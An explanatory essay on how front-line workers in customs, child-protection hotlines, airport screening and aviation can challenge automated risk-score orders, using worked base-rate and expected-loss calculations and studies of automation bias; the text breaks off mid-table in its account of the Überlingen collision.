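# How front-line workers can challenge automated orders and help design the systems that issue them

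## How a risk score becomes an order that a worker must carry out

Software now selects much of the work that people do by hand and in person. Customs administrations use it to choose which containers officers open, and warehouses use it to choose which item a worker fetches next. Workers often see things the software has no data on, and the software is sometimes wrong. A worker who doubts an instruction therefore needs a way to get it changed in time, and an organisation needs a way to build its workers' knowledge into the system before and after launch.

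Customs is a good place to study both. Border procedures are much the same everywhere, and customs offices computerised early. Mikuriya and Cantens's *If algorithms dream of Customs, do customs officials dream of algorithms?* dates this to the 1970s in a few rich countries and to the 1980s onwards in poorer ones. Customs officers have therefore worked with computer-made selections for longer than most workers have.

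A front-line worker is the person who carries out the task and deals directly with the goods, premises or people concerned. An automated order is an instruction from software that this worker must follow unless an allowed exception applies, whereas she is free to decline a recommendation. If she needs a permitted reason or a superior's consent to do something else, the instruction is an order, even if the vendor calls it a recommendation or it appears as one on the screen.

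An override is a worker's decision to act differently from what the system ordered or recommended. A waiver is an override made under a written procedure that requires a recorded reason and sometimes a superior's approval. Escalation means passing a disputed order to someone with the authority to change it. Contestability means that people can challenge a system's outputs and get them corrected.

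### From a declaration to a task

An importer files a declaration that states what the goods are, what they are worth, where they come from and who is bringing them in. Software checks these entries against a set of rules, or feeds them to a statistical model, and computes a risk score, a number by which the system ranks cases according to how likely or how serious a problem is. The simplest version adds up points:

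score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x equals 1 if its rule fires and 0 if it does not. Each w is the weight analysts have given that rule. Suppose a first-time importer earns 15 points, a declared value far below the usual price earns 30, and a route through a port with recent drug seizures earns 25. A consignment with such a low declared value that comes through that port scores 55. One with the same low value from a first-time importer on an ordinary route scores 45.

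Nobody has to act on either score until the administration sets a threshold, the score at which the system issues an order. If the threshold is 50 for a physical inspection and 30 for a check of the papers, an officer has to open the first consignment but only read the documents for the second. The ten-point difference between their scores comes from points that somebody chose.

Customs people call the resulting categories channels or lanes and name them by colour. The Timor-Leste Customs Authority's *Application of Risk Management to the Clearance of Goods in Timor-Leste* (2019), a written operating procedure, defines four. Green-lane goods leave without scrutiny. Blue-lane goods also leave, but officers check the papers afterwards. In the yellow lane, an officer checks tariff classification, origin and value before release. The red lane requires the most work. The officer looks up the compliance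 record of the importer or agent, compares the supporting documents with the declaration, and physically examines the goods until satisfied. The lanes are based on risk profiles, which are fixed combinations of warning signs, with at least three signs per profile where possible. The software also picks some consignments at random, to deter cheating and to test how well the profiles work, so an officer can receive a red-lane order for goods that nobody suspects.

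Points and profiles work well only if staff keep them up to date. ASYCUDA (2022), the programme behind the clearance software used at the port of Conakry in Guinea, reports that the system there at one time sent 55% of declarations to the red lane and 45% to the yellow, so none went through unchecked. The risk team did not update the criteria regularly because it lacked the technical skill. The programme and Guinean customs then built a simpler interface for changing the criteria and a mechanism that calculates a fraud risk for each declaration. To keep profiles current, Timor-Leste's procedure requires staff to review each one within 90 days of switching it on, and to amend or delete those that turn up nothing.

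Many administrations long used blacklists, which are cruder than scores, and inspected any goods whose country of origin was listed. Laporte objects in *Risk management systems* that this leaves no gradation, since a listed origin triggers an inspection even when a well-known and serious importer files the declaration. In the formula above, a blacklist is a rule with enough weight to cross the threshold alone.

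Laporte's alternative replaces the yes-or-no rules with frequencies. For each importer, analysts divide the number of declarations that involved an infraction by the total filed, which gives a figure between 0 and 1. They do the same for each freight agent, product code and country of origin, and then take a weighted average of the figures. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an importer at 0.10, an agent at 0.04 and a product at 0.02 would together give 0.05 + 0.012 + 0.004 = 0.066. More elaborate versions use a regression on past declarations to set the weights and turn the result into a probability. Every version ends by comparing one number with a threshold.

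A red lane is a status in a database. Somebody still has to decide which officer will go to which shed, at what hour and with how much time, a step that descriptions of the software tend to leave out. The score becomes an order to a particular person only when that schedule reaches an officer.

### Why a good system still issues many wrong orders

A hypothetical office receives 10,000 declarations, of which 200 (2%) are irregular. Its system flags 140 of the irregular ones (70%) and mistakenly flags 490 of the other 9,800 (5%). The officers therefore receive 630 orders and find irregularities in 140 of them (22%).

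Those 490 are false alarms, orders to act on a case that turns out to have no problem. An error rate of 5% sounds low, and an officer who knew only that figure might expect nearly every order to be right. The trouble is that honest declarations outnumber irregular ones by 49 to 1, so a small slice of the honest pile is bigger than a large slice of the other. In general, if p is the share of irregular cases, d the share of them that the system flags, and f the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake, then

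share of orders that find something = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Halving the system's false alarms would help more than perfect detection. If the system flagged all 200 irregular declarations but still wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 29% of its orders would concern irregular declarations. If detection stayed at 70% but the system wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the others, the figure would be 36%.

The system is very useful to the officers even though most of its orders are false alarms. The 630 containers they open on its orders include 140 irregular ones, whereas opening 630 at random would turn up about 13. Among the 9,370 declarations that the system lets through, only 60 are irregular, fewer than one in 150. Much of the difficulty of deciding when a worker should be able to refuse an order comes from this combination of usefulness and frequent false alarms.

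Real data look, if anything, less favourable. Laporte tested several scoring methods on twelve months of declarations from the two main customs offices in Dakar, while Senegalese customs was planning to add a scoring module to its own clearance system. Of the 104,697 declarations, 1,105 (1.06%) involved a recorded infraction. The weighted-average method sorted the declarations as follows (the middle row combines six of Laporte's narrower bands).

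| Score | Declarations | With an infraction | Share with an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 98 | 94 | 95.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,165 | 348 | 29.9% |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 8,414 | 552 | 6.6% |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 11,897 | 73 | 0.6% |
| 0 to 0.01 | 83,123 | 38 | 0.05% |

A threshold of 0.02 would send 9,677 declarations to inspection, 9.2% of the total, and catch 90% of the known infractions. That is a good result for a manager, but officers would find nothing in about nine inspections out of ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would more than double the inspections and catch another 73 infractions, one for every 163 extra containers. Under the older practice, inspections found offences even less often. Laporte cites unpublished technical reports from Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal in which heavy inspection regimes often recorded offences in fewer than 3% of cases.

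These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Laporte appears to have tested the scores on the same declarations used to calculate the frequencies, so an importer who filed once and broke the rules once would count as a perfect prediction. The scores would be less accurate on next year's declarations.

In the table, an order from the top band is almost certainly right, and one from just above the threshold is almost certainly a false alarm. If both reach the officer as "red" with no score, she has no way to tell them apart.

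An order to search is not necessarily wrong because the search finds nothing. Mikuriya and Cantens point out that selection by data only ranks options by how uncertain their effects are, and does not establish whether something is true. An order to open a container with a 7% chance of contraband may be a sensible use of an officer's time even though the container will probably turn out to be clean. But the order is pointless if the officer can already see, for example, that the goods are not the ones described in the data. The arithmetic guarantees many false alarms, but these numbers don't show how many of them someone on the spot could have recognized beforehand.

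### The path of an order through Belgian customs

*Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police* (Lenjou, 2025) is the most detailed recent account of such a chain from the inside. Lenjou spent three months in the Belgian customs administration, visited all its central and regional departments and met more than 70 officers. Lenjou then interviewed 39 people from customs, police departments, private industry and European institutions, so the interviewees are not a sample of officers. The study does not count wrong orders or lost seizures, but it is valuable for showing who does what and how people in different parts of the organisation see it.

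Belgium moved to electronic declarations in 2007 with a system called Paperless Customs and Excise. An order now begins at the central risk management department in Brussels, whose staff analyse risks for the whole country and turn them into risk profiles. When a declaration matches a profile, the hit goes to one of the customs regions, where a regional control team, a local branch of the central department, refines the proposed inspection. A control room then schedules the inspection according to how many officers are available, and a first-line officer drives out and inspects the goods.

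Officers told Lenjou that the first-line officer used to pick the goods, decide when and where to inspect them, and carry out the check. Now selection, planning and inspection are separate jobs. During a visit to a control room, an officer explained that staff there avoid looking at the risk profiles behind the selections unless they absolutely have to, so they usually handle an order without checking the reason for it.

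Officers say they can no longer decide what to inspect. They must inspect the consignments on the schedule. If they sense something wrong with another consignment, a regional director told Lenjou, they may not open it unless somebody has planned that inspection. One respondent, R9, said that "the first-line service performs what the computer says", and attributed the change to European rules. But as Lenjou summarises the relevant article of the Union Customs Code, controls should rest *primarily* on risk analysis. That seems to leave some room for an officer's own judgement, so the stricter practice may owe as much to how Belgium organised the work as to the law.

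Officers also have little time. The control room allots a fixed period to each inspection, including the drive and the search for the right goods on site, so a traffic delay leaves less time for the inspection itself. First-line officers also complained that they do not know why the system picked particular goods, which makes it harder to use the remaining time well. An officer who knows that the suspicion concerns the declared value will look at different things from one who knows that it concerns a hidden compartment.

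Customs agencies have good reason to keep risk profiles secret from traders, but this does not require withholding information from the examining officer. Timor-Leste's procedure treats the profiles as confidential and forbids staff to show them to outsiders, but it also requires staff to enter guidance for the officer in a field of the clearance software. A written procedure cannot show whether that guidance is useful in practice.

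After an inspection, Belgian officers fill in a feedback form, which the central department is supposed to use to refine its profiles. Central staff told Lenjou that the answers often lack detail. To judge a profile, they need to know why the goods did or did not comply, not just the result. The officers who would have to write these explanations are working under time pressure, and they have to use three different feedback mechanisms, depending on the type of declaration.

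The design of a form can make this worse. Under Timor-Leste's procedure, an officer who finds an incorrect declaration selects an error code and describes the results in free text. An officer who finds a correct one ticks a box marked "conform" and fills in anything else the form requires. In the hypothetical office above, 490 of the 630 inspections could produce little more than that tick, even though the officer may know exactly what caused the system's error.

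Some risk experts and first-line officers in Belgium get around the forms by talking to each other. A central officer said that they meet while preparing large joint operations, and that the experts then come to understand the timing problems and the paperwork. These contacts happen outside the formal channels, so they depend on who happens to have met whom.

### Did the work become less skilled?

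For *The Micro-Politics of Border Control*, Cote-Boucher (2013) interviewed 32 border officials at five land crossings between Canada and the United States in 2010 and 2011. Before electronic declarations arrived in 1997, officers and clerks at the crossing handled the whole release of a shipment, and officers made most of the decisions about which trucks to inspect and what to look for. By the time of the interviews, officers estimated that an automated system recommended the release of roughly 40 to 60% of shipments, and the agency had begun to move the targeting of suspicious loads to a national centre in Windsor, Ontario. Officers were increasingly carrying out inspections that others had chosen, which Cote-Boucher calls deskilling, and several said they were bored.

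Her interviews also show what kind of knowledge is lost when officers judge goods remotely. One officer had searched many loads of used rags without finding anything, and doubted that a colleague at a distant desk could know that. Another worked at a small rural crossing and had to clear declarations for goods arriving hundreds of kilometres away. He and his colleagues at first sent shoes declared at about a dollar a pair for inspection because the price looked absurd, but it was genuine. Experienced officers, rather than an algorithm, raised these false alarms, because they were judging goods they never saw.

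The Canadian officer in the booth kept the final legal authority to release a truck or send it for inspection, an authority the Belgian accounts do not mention. The automated release was therefore a recommendation in the sense defined above, but the officers still felt diminished.

The Belgian evidence only partly supports the claim of deskilling. Staff from the first line up to senior management told Lenjou that first-line inspection is one of the hardest jobs in the administration. Officers now have to apply rules on security, health and safety as well as customs duty, and the legislation keeps changing; one respondent recalled how the sanctions against Russia had overwhelmed them. Lenjou concludes that technical expertise has replaced personal knowledge as what matters locally, although the regional control teams restore some local knowledge because their members know the area and its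 businesses. So the rest of the job grew harder, but officers lost the skill of choosing what to inspect, which they would need to recognise a bad selection.

### Why officers themselves defend the loss of choice

Several Belgian officers saw an advantage in this for themselves and for the service, and their argument deserves as much weight as the complaints.

The argument for dividing the work is that it makes corruption harder. If one officer chooses the goods, the time and the place and then does the inspection, a drug gang needs to corrupt or threaten only that person. If those tasks are split among a department in Brussels, a regional team, a control room and an officer, bribing the officer achieves very little, because the officer cannot keep a container off the list or arrange to be the one who inspects it. R9, who also regretted that officers had lost their touch, told Lenjou that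 a gang would now have to "bribe the entire verification process". Having little power constrains officers, but it also protects those who work in a port through which cocaine passes, because gangs have little reason to approach them.

Dividing the tasks does not rule out corruption. An officer who gets the container can still falsely report that it was clean. R9 also identified selection as the service most exposed to corruption, which suggests that some of the risk has moved to the people who write profiles and choose goods. Lenjou gives no figures on bribery before and after the change, so the claim depends on what officers believe about their own work. They are well placed to know, but having to work within the system may have influenced how they explained it.

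Any proposal to give front-line workers more say over automated orders has to address the risk of corruption, which depends largely on the kind of override it allows. An officer who can quietly skip an ordered inspection could take a bribe from a smuggler to do so, while one who can only add inspections has much less to offer a smuggler but could still extort money from honest traders by threatening to inspect them. In both cases, the danger comes mainly from decisions that go unrecorded.

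Timor-Leste's procedure, which aims in part to reduce opportunities for abuse, follows this approach. It lets staff move a consignment between lanes in either direction if they have credible information or valid reasons. An officer who doubts the papers of a yellow-lane consignment should send it to red. Every move must be documented with a reason and reported to the relevant manager. This is a waiver, and a corrupt officer who uses it leaves a false statement on file. Writing down the reason also takes time, and Belgian officers already have too little time to explain what they found.

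## Recognising a wrong order in the time available

An officer in Timor-Leste may move a consignment to another lane if she writes down a valid reason, but first she has to notice that something is wrong with the order. She needs evidence that the score left out, and time to look for it before she has to act. She also needs to know roughly why the system picked this consignment, since otherwise she can't tell whether her evidence addresses that reason. For example, an importer's clean record means little if the route raised the score.

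Some of the best evidence on whether workers can recognise a wrong order in time comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a software fault showed trained staff wrong scores. The work resembles customs inspection in that staff decide which reports are worth a visit, and most visits lead to no further action.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. Since August 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on the county's welfare, health and criminal justice records.

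*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the tool produces its number. For every child in the report, one model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest one. If any child's removal score reaches 18, the screen displays an automated order, "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

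After the launch, the county discovered that some of its database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the tool had been scoring some families on incomplete histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores shown. Most were identical or close. The researchers analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out cases in which the law required an investigation or one was already open.

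Staff waived the investigation in 34% of all cases labelled mandatory. Where the label appeared only because of a wrong score, they waived it in 43% of cases and investigated the other 57%.

Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits supported their decisions, as caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others in that range.

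This is encouraging, but staff still followed more than half of the orders that should never have appeared. Below the top band, they also showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, even though they could disregard those without approval. They were better at spotting a danger the score had missed than at recognising that a high score was unfounded. A customs officer with a false alarm faces the second, harder task, although she has the goods in front of her, while the screener has only a voice and some records.

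A "correct" score here is the score the model would have produced from the right data, and it could still be wrong about the family. The caseworkers' decisions are a better test, but they exist only for families that somebody visited.

The tool can still be useful. After its launch, the share of investigations that led to services for a family rose from 18% to 21%. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that hospitalisations for child injuries fell by 21% when workers had an algorithm's support.

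De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners still heard the call and could open the original records, which contained the history that the faulty queries had missed. The screeners had also learned to decide without a score. Both are plausible explanations for how they caught the errors, but the study couldn't test them because it looked back at past events and could not vary the conditions.

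### What the screeners knew, and why they complied anyway

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied the same office in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners, interviewed four supervisors, and sat with two of those supervisors as they made decisions.

Repeated reports about a family tend to raise its score, but screeners could often tell from the phone calls that two parents in a custody dispute were reporting each other. In one case, the tool had counted the record of a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, a parent had old convictions but a clean record over the past decade. Staff also investigated one low-scoring case because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child, and the tool had no data on the visit.

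In the high-score cases, the worker had a theory of why the score was high and a fact showing that this cause didn't matter here. That is a much stronger reason to doubt the score than a feeling that the family sounded all right.

Workers who set scores aside may bring in their own prejudices, but the evidence from Allegheny is fairly reassuring on race. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed slightly after the tool's launch, if it changed at all. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's summary of a related study, credits the staff with reducing disparities in the tool's output. One worker it quotes dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant.

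The screeners' theories about the score were partly guesswork, however, and a worker with a wrong theory can dismiss a sound order in good faith. The county deliberately told them little about the model because it feared that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The screeners bet with each other on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They got a good deal right, such as the extra weight on very young children. But several believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

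A fuller explanation might not have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a display of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded screeners to trust the list and stop opening the records. The most useful reason seems to be one that points the worker to something she can check. A screener who sees "six earlier reports" can find out who made them, whereas "high family risk" doesn't tell her where to look.

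Some screeners and supervisors followed orders even when they were confident the orders were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody had told the workers of a limit, but they believed they had crossed one in some months, and some admitted ordering investigations against their own judgement. They also had to write an explanation for each waiver, which they found tedious. One told the researchers that "the input does not feel like a two-way street," and several said that the replies, if any came, mostly defended the score.

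Workers also believed that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, so the earlier figures may not reflect later practice. The data on wrong scores end in December 2017, sixteen months after the launch. By the time of the interviews, the tool had been in use for about five years, and four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it. Thirteen people's recollections aren't enough to establish that the office had become worse at catching errors, but the conditions that seem to have helped in 2017 had weakened.

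### Accepting too much and ignoring too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It can lead a worker to act on a wrong alarm despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Psychologists call the opposite error the cry-wolf effect. A worker who has answered many false alarms stops taking alarms seriously and ignores some of the true ones.

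Airport security is a good place to measure both, because experimenters can hide a known number of weapons in X-ray images. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave a simulated screening task to 122 professional screeners. Software marked areas of each image that might contain explosives, and the researchers varied how reliable it was. The software added little where the screeners did well unaided, but where they did worse, it helped a lot if it was good at telling explosives from harmless objects.

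The screeners' compliance with the alarms depended on the share of alarms that were true. When the software raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were true, screeners ignored about half the true alarms on difficult targets. The researchers recommend giving staff clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half the alarms are true.

In the hypothetical customs office, officers find something on only 22% of orders. Managers might not see a problem because the system classifies 94.5% of declarations correctly, even though a system that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. The officers see only their own searches, and in most of those they find nothing.

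A customs officer can't dismiss an order with a click, the way a screener can dismiss an alarm. If she no longer trusts the orders, she is more likely to glance into the container and tick "conform". That would be worse than an open refusal, because the record would show a proper inspection and a clean result.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) re-examined the cry-wolf effect in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. (Huegli and Hügli are the same person.) They tested 112 professional screeners at one airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 images and had 15 seconds for each, a limit that many airports use. The software marked 75% of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For some screeners, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For others, they were all on bags that held a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, which the researchers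 call miscues. The remaining screeners got half of each.

The screeners were good at telling true alarms from wrong ones. They also found 90 to 93% of the bombs, so they must have caught most of those that the software had missed. Both results suggest that they did not accept the software's output blindly. But screeners whose software produced miscues missed more knives, a difference of about 8% between the groups. They spent no longer on the images and reported no less trust in the software. A plausible explanation is that some of them examined the marked area, found it harmless and stopped searching.

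These results are milder than those of 2020, but the alarms were also much better, with 48 out of 80 true. The share was that high because 12% of the images contained a bomb. Real threats are extremely rare, and even with the fake ones that airports add, only about 2 to 4% of bags contain a prohibited item. Even if 3% of bags contained a bomb, only a quarter of this software's alarms would be true, a lower share than when screeners in the earlier experiment ignored half of the difficult alarms. So the newer study shows that professionals can judge alarms well when most are true, but not that they would do so with the alarm rates of a customs office.

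The miscues also complicate the case for giving officers a reason with every order. An officer who sees on her screen that she should check the declared value may do that well but miss the false wall at the back of the container. She should have the reason, but she should also have instructions to finish the search after checking the value.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that every bag with an explosives alarm should go to a second search, whatever the screener makes of the image. Removing the screener's discretion seems right for airports, where a second search is fairly quick and a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. It is less convincing for a container that takes an hour to unpack because of a doubtful tariff code.

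### What haste does to judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) recruited people online to solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. Some participants saw its advice before answering. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A control group had no AI.

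In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. The timer for each puzzle showed a suggested time of 60 seconds, but people could take longer.

| | No AI | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy, timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, no timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
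| Followed poor advice, no timer | – | 41% | 36% |
| Followed poor advice, timer | – | 59% | 44% |

(An inferior medicine earned half credit for accuracy, and "poor advice" covers both wrong and inferior recommendations.)

With the advice shown first, the timer raised the share of poor advice that people followed from 41% to 59%. But it lowered accuracy by only about 3 points for people with advice, compared with 15 for people without it. Hurried people relied on the AI more, and they also had more to gain from it. Whether haste is dangerous depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

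An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, did not find a significant increase. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and followed poor advice 56% of the time with timers and 51% without. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept working fast after a timer was removed, which would have made the two conditions more alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, though the second experiment is consistent with it. If customs officers also keep up a rushed pace, occasionally scheduling more time for a decision won't undo the habits they form over a rushed month.

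*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the design of the screen can make people think harder. Online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used designs intended to make them think, which required them to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the advice. The analysis covered 199 people.

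When the AI was wrong, 8% of people given an immediate explanation identified the right ingredient, compared with 27% of those using a design that forced them to think and 49% of those with no AI. The forcing design therefore recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. This gives reason to doubt that explanations will help workers catch errors, because most people accepted the wrong advice along with its explanation.

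Across all the questions, though, people did about equally well with either kind of design (56% and 57%). Those who had to think probably also turned down a little more good advice. People did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy mental effort gained the most.

Both studies tested members of the public on invented tasks, so their percentages don't apply to professionals with years of practice and something at stake, though the direction of the effects is easier to believe. An officer will know that the system sent her, but the screen could withhold the detailed reason until she has looked at the papers and the outside of the load and noted her own view.

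Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice added 14 seconds to a 41-second puzzle, about a third. An exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues suggests when the delay might be worthwhile. Among people who tended to follow poor advice, accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others gained little. So it would make sense to ask workers for their own judgement first only on doubtful orders, such as those just above the threshold.

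### When a five-minute check is worth making

Suppose an inspection costs 60 minutes of work, and a missed irregularity does as much harm as the loss of 1,200 minutes. If p is the chance that the consignment is irregular, a waiver has an expected cost of 1,200p. Waiving is therefore cheaper than inspecting when

1,200p < 60, or p < 5%

In the hypothetical office, an officer who knows only that the system issued an order has a 22% chance of finding something if she inspects. She should still inspect, because an inspection takes 60 minutes and a waiver would lose 267 on average.

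Now suppose the system flagged a load of floor tiles for its low declared value. The officer looks through the open door and sees chipped tiles in cartons marked as factory seconds. She judges that she would see this ten times as often with an honest shipment as with an irregular one. Before she looked, the odds of an irregularity were 140 to 490, or 2 to 7. Dividing by ten gives odds of 2 to 70, which is a probability of 2/72, or 2.8%. A waiver now has an expected loss of 33 minutes and saves her about 27.

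Weaker evidence might not be enough. To lower the chance that a shipment isn't clean from 22% to 5%, the evidence has to be at least 5.4 times as likely with a clean shipment as with one that isn't. An importer's friendly manner is much weaker evidence than that.

Looking takes time too. If the check lasts five minutes and turns up evidence this strong in a share q of cases, it pays when

27q > 5, or q > about 19%

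When the check finds nothing useful, she inspects as ordered and has lost five minutes.

If half of the clean consignments and 5% of the irregular ones showed such evidence, the officers would waive 252 of 630 orders. They would save about 60 hours, after subtracting the time spent on checks and the harm from the seven irregular consignments they let through. Managers who adopt the rule should expect some misses of this kind.

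The right decision also depends heavily on the score. In Laporte's data from Dakar, about 6.6% of declarations scoring between 0.02 and 0.1 involved an infraction. Evidence 1.4 times as likely with a clean shipment as with one involving an infraction would lower that chance to below 5%. In the top band, 96% of declarations involved an infraction, and even evidence ten times as likely with a clean shipment would leave a 70% chance of one. The rule is therefore of little use to an officer who sees only "red" and not the score.

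The least reliable number here is the "ten times", which is the officer's own estimate. She may count the same evidence twice. If the importer's good record has already lowered the score, she shouldn't lower the odds for it again. Smugglers can also learn what reassures her and print "factory seconds" on their cartons. And she rarely finds out when she was wrong, because nobody opens the containers she waves through. Airport screeners have a similar problem, because real threats almost never occur. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, many airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, partly to give screeners regular feedback.

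The rule does not suit an order that the system issued at random, because the 60 and the 1,200 leave out the value of such an inspection as a deterrent and a test. The calculation also omits the trader's gain from a justified waiver, which would raise the threshold a little.

Rare catastrophes lower the threshold, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that one irregular consignment in a thousand contains something so dangerous that missing it does as much harm as losing 1,200,000 minutes. That adds 1,200 minutes to the average harm from a miss and halves the threshold to 2.5%. The tiles, at 2.8%, are now above it, so the officer should inspect them. She could not have worked this out at the container door, because no individual officer sees enough cases to know how common such consignments are. For explosives, or anything else that could kill many people, the administration has to decide in advance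 which orders an officer may not waive on her own.

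## Ways to challenge an order, from seconds to days

If an administration forbids officers to waive certain orders on their own, an officer who doubts one needs somebody to take it to. Both people need to know the rules beforehand, because they won't have time to work them out while a lorry is waiting.

In the floor tile example, the administration has to decide who may question the order to open the load. The officer at the door should be able to, but a colleague who searched the same firm's goods last week may know more than she does. The administration also has to decide what counts as grounds for a challenge. Sensible grounds include a fact the score left out, a mistake in the data, a danger in carrying out the order, and a conflicting order. A hunch that the container is clean shouldn't be enough, since most inspections find nothing.

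Somebody with the authority to change the order then has to rule on the dispute by a deadline. There also has to be a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the order stands, a busy supervisor can defeat every challenge by not picking up the phone. If it lapses, smugglers benefit whenever the office is busy. Afterwards, somebody has to record the order, the objection, the ruling and what the officer eventually found, or the system will issue the same wrong order again.

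That leaves the question of what happens to the container while the two of them argue.

### Comply, hold or refuse

There are three possible interim rules. Under "comply and contest afterwards", the worker carries out the order and objects later. Under "hold", nobody does anything to the goods until there is a ruling. Under "refuse until reviewed", she carries on as if the order didn't exist, and it binds her only if a reviewer upholds it.

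A small calculation helps to choose between them. Let p be the chance that the reviewer would cancel the order. Let W be the harm of carrying out an order that the reviewer would cancel, D the cost of waiting for the ruling, and M the harm of ignoring an order that the reviewer would uphold. If the reviewer always rules correctly, the expected losses are

comply: pW

hold: D

refuse: (1 − p)M

In the hypothetical customs office, an unnecessary inspection wastes 60 minutes. Suppose that asking for a ruling takes 15 minutes of staff time, ten of the officer's while she waits and five of a supervisor's. If she releases a container she should have inspected, the office loses 267 minutes on average but saves the 60 minutes the inspection would have taken, a net loss of 207 minutes.

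Compare this with an order to destroy a load of fruit because its data match a pest warning. The fruit is worth €20,000, a day in cold storage costs €500, and releasing infested fruit would cause €200,000 of damage. If the reviewer is as likely to cancel each order as to uphold it, the expected losses are as follows.

| Interim rule | Inspect a container | Destroy a load of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and contest afterwards | 30 minutes | €10,000 |
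| Hold | 15 minutes | €500 |
| Refuse until reviewed | 104 minutes | €100,000 |

Holding is the better choice in both columns, but only because the doubt is so strong. Holding beats complying when p is greater than D/W, which is 25% for the container and 2.5% for the fruit. An officer with a mild doubt should open the container and complain later, but even a slight doubt justifies keeping the fruit until somebody has looked at it, because losing the fruit is irreversible and worse than losing an hour.

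Refusing an order until someone reviews it makes sense when obeying could do lasting harm and leaving the job undone would do little. A warehouse worker whose screen shows an order to fetch an item from under a leaning rack should stay out and fetch something else while she waits for a supervisor.

The choice is hardest when acting and waiting can both do irreversible harm. The organisation then has to settle the dispute in advance, or make sure somebody can settle it very quickly.

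### Seconds: orders that pilots may not second-guess

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which tells pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The pilots have five seconds to start responding, and two and a half seconds if the system then strengthens or reverses the command.

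Despite its name, a resolution advisory is an order in the sense used here. Pilots must follow it at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Some exceptions are set in advance, and warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground take priority. If an air traffic controller tells the crew to do something else, the crew answers "unable, TCAS RA" and follows the advisory. Once the crew has reported the advisory, the controller must acknowledge it and must not try to change the aircraft's flight path.

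EUROCONTROL says that nobody can tell in real time whether one of these advisories is needed. A pilot who thinks he can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one, or the other crew may be about to follow an advisory of their own. Many advisories do look unnecessary. In Europe, more than two-thirds are issued while the aircraft are still at least as far apart as air traffic rules require.

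Pilots have another reason not to use their own judgement. When both aircraft have the system, the first to react transmits whether it has selected up or down, and the other then selects the opposite. A crew that disobeys undermines the other crew's escape as well as its own. In customs, by contrast, one officer's waiver doesn't make the next container more dangerous.

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 showed what can happen when people disagree about which order takes priority. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 60 passengers were flying at the same level on crossing paths, and Zurich air traffic control was handling both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, covers the last minute almost second by second.

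| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
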